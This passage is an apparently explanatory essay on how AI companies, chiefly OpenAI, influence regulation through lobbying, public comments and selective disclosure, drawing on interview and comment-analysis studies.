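That study covers the whole industry and counts what appeared in articles, so it provides little evidence of what companies do in private. It also does not show that a claim is false just because it suits a company. Some rules stifle innovation, and legislators have to judge each case on its merits.

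Advocacy is easier to see at OpenAI, for example in Altman's meetings with lawmakers in 2023 and Lehane's efforts to persuade governors. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, citing Perrigo's article on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels among others.

Written comments to federal agencies may matter less than critics assume. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. OpenAI made its March 2025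 submission in response to a federal request of this kind, and anyone could read and answer it. Studies of comments cannot measure the effect of a conversation between Lehane and a governor, which leaves no such record.

Information management is the channel that best fits Cunningham's complaint. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies withhold important facts about their systems and promote favourable examples. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before Lehane joined, so he did not start this practice. Pachocki's essay is a good counterexample, because in it he told the public that one of OpenAI's main safety methods was getting worse.

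The interviewees also disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another thought large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. OpenAI's August 2026 request to strengthen SB 53 fits both explanations. How OpenAI responds to a rule that would place a new burden on it is a better test of its motives. The company has accepted outside audits, but it has not accepted a regulator that can stop a release.
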